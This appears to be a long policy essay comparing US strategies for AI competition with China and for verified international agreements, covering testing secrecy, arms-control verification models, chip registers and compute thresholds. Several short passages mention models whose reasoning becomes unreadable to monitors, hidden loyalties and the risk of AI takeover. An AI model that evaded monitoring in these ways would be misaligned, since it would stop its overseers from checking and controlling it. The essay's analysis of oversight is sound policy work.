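The United States has no born-secret rule for AI, and companies still largely decide how much to publish about their methods. But the government has become secretive about how it tests models. CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reprints the June executive order with comments from the think tank's researchers. The order set up a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities and decide which models are powerful enough for government review. James Sanders of CNAS called the classified process unusual, because testers often hide their questions but routinely publish their methods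 and results. He thought it would give officials more freedom to choose which models to cover but require the public to trust them much more.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order did not classify the review framework itself. But when officials finished the framework around the start of August, they planned to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Chris McGuire of CFR objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for the world's most important technology.

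The American non-profit Protect Democracy then sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, as Allen (2026) announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The two sides reached an agreement about the request in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

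In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 records set out for AI labs which partners may use a model before its release. The government says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the list of partners comes from companies' confidential customer lists.

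ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) found in November that CAISI, the government's testing centre, has also stopped publishing its research. Senator Ted Budd had already asked the White House in June to let CAISI publish again. Budd wants to keep the United States ahead in AI and argued that CAISI's work had helped by exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models, according to Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Someone who wants a lead can therefore have good reasons to publish test results.

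Some of the government's secrecy is easy to defend, because a company that knew the exact questions and threshold could train a model to score just below it, and detailed results might help hackers. But officials could publish the rules without the questions. Secrecy also makes diplomacy harder. Eleven days after the refusal, Bessent said he expected to exchange testing methods with China. To do that, American officials would have to either declassify part of their own process first or offer China a different one.

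### The case for publishing how labs train models

Plan A takes the opposite approach. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo lists "total research transparency" as the plan's second principle, after buying time. Labs would make nearly all their code and experiments public as they worked. Outsiders could rent compute to run their own experiments on the newest models. The weights, customers' data and a few other things would stay secret.

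The AI Futures Project hopes that openness would weaken the race. A company that had to share any better algorithm immediately would have less reason to look for one. It would have even less reason to look for algorithms that make models harder to monitor, for example by letting them reason in a form that people can't read. Openness would also make it harder for a company or government to train a model with hidden loyalties.

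Independent checks would become easier too. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a member of METR's staff, describes the current limits on them. When METR studied the risk that companies might lose control of their AI, it had to show in advance how each question related to that risk. It could ask whether a model reasoned in an unreadable form, but it couldn't ask a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and press staff reviewed the companies' answers, and for months only a small group inside METR could see and discuss all of them. When more people joined the discussion, they raised many new points. Such rules seriously handicap investigators who don't yet know what they are looking for.

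The blog's author accepts that full openness would wipe out enormously valuable trade secrets and give away much of the American lead over China. The author expects to settle for outside auditors with more limited access.

Openness would also help secret projects. The AI Futures Project very roughly guesses that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency. If researchers worked inside secure sites and auditors released only edited reports, about 47% would still leak, mostly through people coming and going. Cutting the figure to 14% would require barring researchers and auditors from leaving the sites or sending information out.

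By these guesses, a secret project would get about 1.4 times as much of the new progress under total transparency as under moderate secrecy. This drawback is real but limited, because moderate secrecy protects so little. The AI Futures Project accepts the drawback because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects, and because Plan A should leave fewer new algorithms to leak.

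These averages are less reassuring about a rare, very large discovery. If somebody published a way to train superintelligence on a few hundred chips, inspectors probably couldn't stop people from using it. Sharing the method only between Washington and Beijing would keep it from terrorists but might not save the agreement, because each government could use it on chips hidden from the other. Total transparency could also discourage companies from looking for faults in their own models, since they would have to publish whatever they found.

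### Why inspections can make a deal unsafe

One government can check another's compliance without publishing anything. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) examines how much the inspecting government needs to see and when it sees too much. Arms races cost so much that two rivals could usually both do better by limiting their weapons, so Coe and Vaynman ask, as Fearon did about war, why rivals rarely reach such agreements. A country could remove its rival's fear of cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere, which would cost little compared with an arms race. That fear, though often blamed, therefore doesn't by itself explain the lack of agreements.

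To explain why countries don't do this, Coe and Vaynman model two states, one that might arm and one that might monitor it.

1. Without a deal, the first state arms in secret. The second may respond by arming or attacking, and both pay the cost.
2. A deal rewards the first state for not arming and withdraws the reward if the second catches it cheating. This works only if the chance of catching it is high enough, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.
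3. Spies and satellites sometimes provide a high enough chance by themselves. The two states can then make a deal without inspectors.
4. If they don't, the first state has to admit inspectors, who may also learn where its defences are weak. The second state must not gain so much from this knowledge that it would rather break the deal and use it. This is the security requirement.
5. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring meets both requirements.

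A simplified version with numbers shows when this happens. Let *t* be the chance that monitoring catches a forbidden training run in time. Cheating is worth *G* to a country that gets away with it and costs *L* if monitors catch it. By the same reasoning as for MAIM's threat of sabotage, the country will comply if

*t* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose that keeping the deal is worth *V* to the monitoring country, and that breaking it to exploit what the monitors have learned would be worth *E* × *t*. The monitoring country will keep the deal if

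*t* ≤ *V* / *E*.

The table uses 40 for *L* and 24 for *V* throughout.

| Situation | *G* | *E* | Lowest chance that deters cheating | Highest chance that is safe to allow | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections reveal little else | 60 | 30 | 60% | 80% | Yes |
| Inspections reveal a lot | 60 | 60 | 60% | 40% | No |
| Inspections reveal little else, but AI is more decisive | 360 | 30 | 90% | 80% | No |

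If inspections reveal little besides cheating, any chance of detection from 60% to 80% satisfies both countries. But if they also reveal a lot of other information, monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating exposes too much. More decisive AI has a similar effect, because it makes cheating more tempting. Coe and Vaynman's full model also lets a country expel the inspectors before it starts to cheat.

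In the full model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal only whether a country is complying, however tempting it is to cheat. A government that detected cheating immediately could respond just as it would have without a deal. This weakens Aschenbrenner's argument that AI is too decisive for a treaty, but it doesn't remove the problem, because a pause changes the two countries' starting positions. A leading country that had stopped training AI for a year could not respond as strongly as if it had continued.

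### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three rivalries that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries, including the one between the United States and Iraq. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. It had hidden earlier programmes so well that some were discovered only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, so Washington wasn't willing to rely on spies and satellites.

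Inspectors therefore needed to search Saddam's palaces and question the security office that had concealed the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing the danger that inspections posed. Washington took his resistance to inspections as a sign that he still had weapons, which contributed to the war in 2003.

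Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory making civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers, and only inspectors could check whether it had. Britain opposed inspections because its military stocks had fallen dangerously low. The head of the Admiralty worried that inspections would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

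During the Cold War, talks on freezing nuclear missiles failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded after satellites made missile silos easier to count. The INF Treaty covered mobile missiles that satellites could miss, so American negotiators first demanded inspections at any time and place, but then realised they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could detect a banned missile as it left without revealing the design of permitted ones.

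The INF talks are probably the best evidence for the theory, because a less revealing form of inspection made a deal easier while the missiles stayed the same. But Soviet politics also changed, as Gorbachev's government decided that its generals were resisting inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The danger of inspections in each case is also hard to measure except from what officials wrote, and officials who disliked a treaty for other reasons could exaggerate it. The theory may therefore explain past failures better than it predicts new ones.

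### What an inspector would learn from a data centre

A large AI data centre is hard to hide, but Daley points out that the same chips may serve customers, researchers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are used to train. The answers would also show how quickly a country could mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading lab organises its work.

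Better monitoring technology can make this worse. AI that is good at spotting forbidden training is also good at working out other secrets from the same records. Even a simple series of reports might reveal how often a lab runs experiments, especially if analysts combine it with satellite images and hiring data. Governments must also worry about what future AI could learn from records that a rival has stored. In the simplified model, better analysis raises *t* but also *E*.

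Daley describes how secrecy and distrust can reinforce each other. A government that fears spying shares less, which makes its rival more doubtful. Politicians who oppose the deal use those doubts to demand stronger proof, which requires more intrusive inspections and increases the fear of spying. Opponents of a complete nuclear test ban did something similar when they argued that a cheat could muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavity. This was possible, but they emphasised the assumptions that made it easiest.

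To slow this cycle, Daley wants monitoring systems to have "filterability". They should separate the answer about compliance from other information and let the inspected country check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. The INF sensor did part of this for missiles.

### Checking computations without seeing them

A group led by Oxford researchers proposed a way to do this for AI in 2025. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a system that would work roughly as follows:

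1. As a data centre runs, its hardware produces a short string called a cryptographic commitment for each piece of code or data. The string doesn't reveal the original, but it lets the owner prove later that the original hasn't changed.
2. The two governments build a neutral data centre together, inspect its hardware and keep watching it.
3. The owner sends encrypted copies of its code and data there, and the computers check that they match the commitments.
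4. The other government sends its own secret tests, which run on the owner's data inside the neutral centre.
5. Both governments get the results, such as whether a training run broke a rule, but neither sees the other's secrets.

The commitments could come from security features already in some leading AI chips or from new devices on the data centre's network. Adding new features to the chips would take several years, and nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Network devices might take only several months to design, build and install, and they can use older and simpler chips, which the two countries could make together. The network approach still needs research on its cost and on how to use it at scale.

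The neutral data centre wouldn't have to examine everything. If it checks a random fraction *f* of the records, and a forbidden run leaves *n* of them, the chance of checking at least one of those is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Checking 1% of the records would have a more than 99% chance of finding a run that left 500 records, but only about an 18% chance of finding one that left 20. A limit on very large runs could therefore work without much disclosure, whereas a ban on small experiments would need far more checking. This assumes that the records are complete and that the tests can detect forbidden work.

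In the simplified model, private checks help by reducing *E*. Cutting *E* from 60 to 30 makes a deal possible when *G* is 60. If AI were more decisive, *E* would have to fall below about 27.

Harack and colleagues think governments couldn't yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after a few years of serious work. They reach this view despite assuming that developers can train large models across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that treaties may have to cover secret military uses. They are much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for AI in weapons.

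Actual demonstrations are far more modest. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but that work doesn't show that a whole system could resist a hostile state. The neutral data centre would be an obvious target for spies. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor as one way to avoid the conflict between transparency and security, but warn that a rival might infiltrate it, as happened in Iraq. Private checks at declared sites don't reveal undeclared ones, so governments would still need satellites and spies.

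### Confidence-building measures

Governments could begin with confidence-building measures, which reassure a rival without limiting what either side may build. Advance notice of a large training run would reveal its timing but not necessarily its methods. A list of large civilian data centres would mostly confirm what satellite images already show. Harack and colleagues also want governments to keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that inspectors could visit later with less risk. A government could do this without a rival's agreement.

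Joint tests of monitoring equipment would be more ambitious. Scientists from many countries spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before governments adopted their ideas in the 1996 test ban treaty. Daley thinks AI needs a similar effort in much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial or parallel national exercises. Engineers would measure how quickly each device detects a forbidden training run and what other information it reveals. Detection must be fast because an inspector who discovers the run after someone has copied the finished model can no longer stop the model from spreading.

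## Can any order of steps serve both plans?

Someone who wants an American lead could support joint tests of monitoring equipment, because the tests wouldn't slow any American company down. Agreeing on what should come before and after the tests is harder. Governments could take the steps in at least five different orders, and one way to compare these is by how useful the early steps would still be if the plan changed halfway.

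### Lead first, then a deal

This order works only if the United States gets far enough ahead that Beijing admits it, and if American leaders still want a deal when they feel they no longer need one. The plan is most likely to fail at the switch from competing to negotiating, because a bigger lead makes it easier to keep racing or to sabotage rivals instead. As in the bargaining example, a bigger lead also gives the leading country a reason to refuse equal terms it would once have accepted.

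Congress could write the conditions for an offer into law before the lead exists. Aschenbrenner, who made the best-known case for this order, doesn't suggest anything like that.

If Washington decided to negotiate early after all, it could still use its secure labs, its trained officials and its controls on chipmaking machines. A ban on finished chips would help less, because it would have made some of them hard to track. A secret national project would make negotiating harder, since Beijing would have to trust a list of data centres from a government that had been hiding one.

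### A deal first, then regulated competition

This is the order in Plan A, where the two governments count chips, pause training, and then let companies compete under a shared ceiling. It needs inspection equipment that isn't ready, and both governments must want to use it. The plan will probably never start, as the AI Futures Project's own estimate of 3 to 15% implies.

If the governments did sign, the next weak point would be withdrawal. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country may leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking machines. If it later starts to build superintelligence, the remaining members may sabotage the project or, as a last resort, attack it. Scher and colleagues concede that these withdrawal terms are hard to enforce. North Korea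 left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and the United States or China would be much harder to punish. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures negotiators could add, such as switches that let each government permanently shut down the other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.

An early collapse would do little harm to someone who wants a lead. Each country would have learned how much compute the other has. A collapse after a long pause would be worse, but if the pause had held both countries back, the gap between their models should be about the same as before. The danger for Washington is that China might use the pause to build chip factories.

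### Compete while building the tools for a deal

The United States could keep racing while also paying for verification research, a chip register and more expert staff. The Institute for Progress's 23 recommendations come close to this. Of the five orders, this one requires the least from everyone, and nearly all of its early steps stay useful whatever happens. Marsh thinks such preparations have few harmful side effects under any of the four plans.

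The drawback is that AI development doesn't slow down in the meantime. If monitoring equipment takes one to two years and serious work starts in January 2027, it will be ready between January 2028 and January 2029. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they are right, the equipment will arrive after it is needed.

The tools might also end up serving only one side. An official who needs results this year will ask for a tracker that catches smugglers, and may never get round to requesting one that a Chinese inspector would trust.

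### Regulate at home, then invite China to match

Daniel Kokotajlo's group said in the summer of 2026 that this order might work better in practice than starting with a treaty. Two of its members, Larsen and Dean, have since proposed a detailed version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They want AI companies to publish regular figures on how they use their compute, and an independent auditor to check those figures. Each company would record every job its chips run, how many chip-hours the job takes and what it is for.

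The companies would then have to move compute away from research that makes AI more capable. In one example, a company cuts that research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use that year to arrange Plan A or a full halt.

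A one-year delay is longer than the current American lead, so a great deal depends on whether China slows down too. Suppose the lead is *L* months, the delay amounts to *D* months in which American models stand still, and Chinese labs lose a fraction *d* of their usual progress because they have less to copy. The lead that remains is

*L* − *D* × (1 − *d*).

If the United States has a nine-month lead and the delay lasts 12 months, China draws level if *d* is 25%, but the United States stays three months ahead if *d* is 50%. The outcome therefore depends heavily on tilmanr and Schaeffer's question of how much of China's capability comes from American models, which nobody can answer well yet.

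The other worry is that American companies might cheat. Dean and Larsen (2026) say on the proposal's website that their basic auditing method would fail against companies determined to beat it, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company under a 15% cap might actually be using 21%.

The idea has some support in the industry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles that Amodei proposes for American law, including giving outside evaluators the same access as employees and setting a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Dean and Larsen think their records could also be used to check whether companies comply with a similar limit, one that makes them wait before using a new model for research.

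The early steps would largely remain useful if the government changed its plan. A government that decided to race could lift the cap at once and would still know how much compute its companies had. One that wanted a treaty would have auditors who had already practised on American data centres, and it could offer Beijing a system that American companies already followed. While the cap lasted, companies would have more compute for customers, which fits Anthropic's aim of selling American AI abroad. The cap would also give engineers about a year to work on monitoring equipment, the minimum they need according to Astral Codex Ten. This order therefore works well alongside building the tools for a deal, because each makes up for a weakness in the other.

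### Narrow agreements widened in stages

Scher and colleagues describe six stages that lead to their halt. They offer them as one possible path and don't recommend it over others.

| Stage | What governments do | Effect on an American lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections; start tracking chips; pay for verification research | Almost none |
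| 2 | Set up secure lines between senior officials; exchange confidential yearly reports; warn each other of large training runs | Beijing learns more about the scale and timing of American work |
| 3 | Negotiate the limits on training, chips and research; test the inspections | Small until the limits start |
| 4 | Bring the agreement into force | Training of larger models stops |
| 5 | Work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and concentration of power | The halt continues |
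| 6 | Build superintelligence with joint safeguards | No separate American lead |

Someone who wants to win could accept the first three stages without giving up much. The two governments already have parts of stages one and two, because they set up a dialogue and an incident channel in September 2026. Declaring their chips to each other would be a much bigger step.

This order is most likely to fail between stages three and four, where reports and tests turn into limits. A government could stay at stage two indefinitely and call it progress, much as the superpowers banned some nuclear tests and kept building warheads. The stages also take time. Scher and colleagues give no dates, but even if each of the first three stages took only six months, the limits would start in mid-2028.

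Widening the agreement also means bringing in other countries. In a separate essay, MIRI explains that outsiders cause trouble even if they have no plans for superintelligence, because members have to pay to monitor them and a few researchers who move there could make a big difference. It proposes offering newcomers access to supervised chips and help with the cost of monitoring, while members refuse to import AI services from countries that stay out. Members would also forbid their citizens to assist banned research anywhere. Outsiders would struggle to replace worn-out chips, because nearly every stage of advanced chipmaking depends on a few companies in the United States and allied countries. American export controls were based on the same reasoning, so a government that had practised enforcing them against China could later help enforce an agreement that included China.

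### Four steps that either plan could use

Most of these orders rely on the same few tools. A register of chips is the simplest. Marsh describes a database that lists the location and owner of every AI chip above a certain speed. American intelligence agencies could look for chips abroad, and the government could probably use the Defense Production Act, which gives it powers over industry, to demand information about domestic ones.

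Scher and colleagues would require anyone with more than 16 H100s to report them, and officials would compare the reports with sales records from chip designers and server makers. An H100 draws 700 watts, so a site with 100,000 of them needs about 70 megawatts before cooling. Inspectors could visit any building with an unexplained demand for power, and they would also check aluminium smelters in case any had been converted into data centres. Owners of small clusters would move their chips into shared monitored buildings, perhaps in return for cheap electricity.

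Someone who wants a lead could use the register to catch smugglers and measure China's compute, and an agreement could use it as the starting point for the count. The Institute for Progress was still asking for a register in August 2026. Nvidia has since said that foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, will have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The tool confirms the identity and location of Nvidia products so that the Commerce Department can audit them. This private scheme covers only part of what a register would, because it leaves out American sites and other companies' chips. An agreement would need much more.

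Inference-only equipment, which limits a data centre to running approved models, is further from ready. Marsh suggests that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could help pay for it, but the demonstrations Daley describes cover only six limited tasks. The equipment would have to confirm that a model's weights never change, because looking for signs of one huge training run is no longer enough. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well after their initial training. On an index of capabilities, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting feedback.

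Under an agreement to pause, the kit would let companies keep earning money. A government that wanted a lead could require the kit in foreign data centres that rent to Chinese customers, who could then run models there but not train them. But the kit wouldn't stop an approved model from doing AI research, and this limitation becomes more serious as models improve.

Building expertise in government costs the least and takes effect soonest. Marsh thinks the White House and the Commerce Department would benefit most from it, and would put new specialists in small teams with a wide remit. CAISI already employs such specialists. Marsh sees a minor risk that capable staff would help an administration take control of the AI industry.

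Chip sales with location checks are the closest to becoming law. The Chip Security Act is one of three chip bills that negotiators may add to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), building inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves could satisfy the act. The chip industry's trade association had called such tracking "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that they could do it.

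The details of the Chip Security Act may matter more than whether it passes. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee approved in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism of its choosing. One option is "periodic" audits, which Rehman thinks would give smugglers time to move things before the auditors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sensible, and random visits would fix the problem. Scher and colleagues write that a determined government could probably tamper with the tracking software on today's chips, so location checks are a better defence against smugglers than against the Chinese government.

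### An example: chip sales in return for location checks

Suppose Washington lets China buy 100,000 H200s every three months for two years. The chips go to data centres China has named, and each new batch ships only if the earlier ones have passed their checks. The numbers are invented, but 400,000 chips a year is less than half of what CNAS thought the January 2026 rule would allow.

| Time | What happens | Who gains | How someone could cheat |
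|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first sale | China names the sites | Washington learns where the chips will be | China names only sites it doesn't mind showing; Washington gives the addresses to military planners |
| Year one | 400,000 chips arrive | Chinese labs get compute and Nvidia gets revenue | China moves chips between audits or reports working ones as scrap; Washington delays a batch to win an unrelated concession |
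| Start of year two | Beijing asks to see American data centres in return | People who want a treaty get a list that covers both countries | Either side leaves out a secret site |
| Middle of year two | Talks fail after six batches | China keeps 600,000 chips | No rules are left to break |

China's main reason to behave is that it wants the next batch. Let *n* be the number of batches still to come, *v* the value of each to Beijing, *u* the extra value of secretly diverting one batch, and *t* the chance that the checks catch this. If Beijing would keep the diverted chips but get no more, it should comply as long as

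*t* × *n* × *v* > *u*.

If *u* is twice *v* and the checks work half the time, the threat works only while more than four batches are still to come, so it would stop working halfway through the programme. Washington could avoid this by never naming a last batch, or by selling chips that need a renewed licence to keep working, so that a cheat would lose the chips it already had. Beijing might well refuse such chips, since it has complained about backdoors in Nvidia's H20.

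What would the failure in year two cost? Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100. The 600,000 chips would therefore add at most about 30% to China's stock. If better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, as Egan estimated, 30% more compute is worth

8 × log₂ 1.3 ≈ 3 months

of the American lead. If half of the chips merely replaced ones that China would have smuggled or made itself, the cost would be about a month and a half. That is a noticeable loss for someone who wants a lead, but not a disastrous one, and American officials would have learned something about Chinese data centres.

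The loss could be larger for people who want an agreement. If China scattered the 600,000 chips after the talks failed, they would outnumber the 500,000 hidden chips that *AI 2040* assumes in total. Emptying several huge data centres takes time and is hard to hide, and inspectors would know the chips' serial numbers and last addresses, but they would be starting again in worse conditions.

Renting would avoid most of this. If Chinese companies rented the same 600,000 chips in data centres in Malaysia or Thailand, the chips' owners could cut off access the day the talks failed. The Commerce Department's November rule is meant to prevent such rentals, but it works through licences, so a later administration could license some rentals on condition that the data centre accepts inspectors.

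### Deadlines that force a choice

Some of these opportunities won't last. The number of chips in the world keeps growing, and a register of only new chips would not be enough. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if their share of the total is shrinking.

China's own chip production also limits how long conditional sales can work. They give Washington influence only while Chinese companies want American chips, and Beijing reportedly wants its new data centres to use mostly domestic ones. Location checks on Nvidia's products won't reveal much about those data centres. Marsh is fairly hopeful about tightening controls on chipmaking machines while relaxing them on chips whose location can be verified. This would keep China interested in American chips for longer, though it could also speed up China's efforts to build its own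 machines.

The amount of compute needed to train a model may set the most pressing deadline. Anthropic revealed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called this very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Plan A involves publishing better algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors are watching every cluster large enough to use them. One reply pointed out that "most" might not include the strongest models.

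Even so, some arithmetic supports the concern. If each H100 sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, 500,000 hidden chips could carry out 10²⁶ operations in a little over two days. A secret project would also need good methods and many experiments, so it couldn't produce a leading model that quickly, but the final training run wouldn't hold it back.

Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring. Those chips would need about 200 years for the same training run. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after a little under five years of progress, 16 chips could train an equally capable model in one year. At the tenfold rate that the Institute for Progress considers possible, this would take about 2.3 years of progress. A ban on research would slow that progress, which is an argument for MIRI's plan over Plan A, but people would still have the knowledge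 they had before the ban.

Regulators can lower their thresholds for a while. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has recommended since June that American rules for large developers start at 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said this would probably affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. He also wants rules to take account of what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

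Labs could also limit a direct measure of progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that each lab adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. A lab would not cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its AI. Kaplan welcomes shared measures and published Anthropic's figures, but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, so labs under a limit would probably do more of that, and Lorica notes that they could also use the wait to find better ways to train. Unlike a compute limit, a loss limit would still account for better algorithms, because a lab that had one would reach the limit sooner.

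Neither kind of limit works on a cluster that nobody knows about, and sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers. A government that wins first and negotiates several years later may need its inspectors to look for clusters that small.
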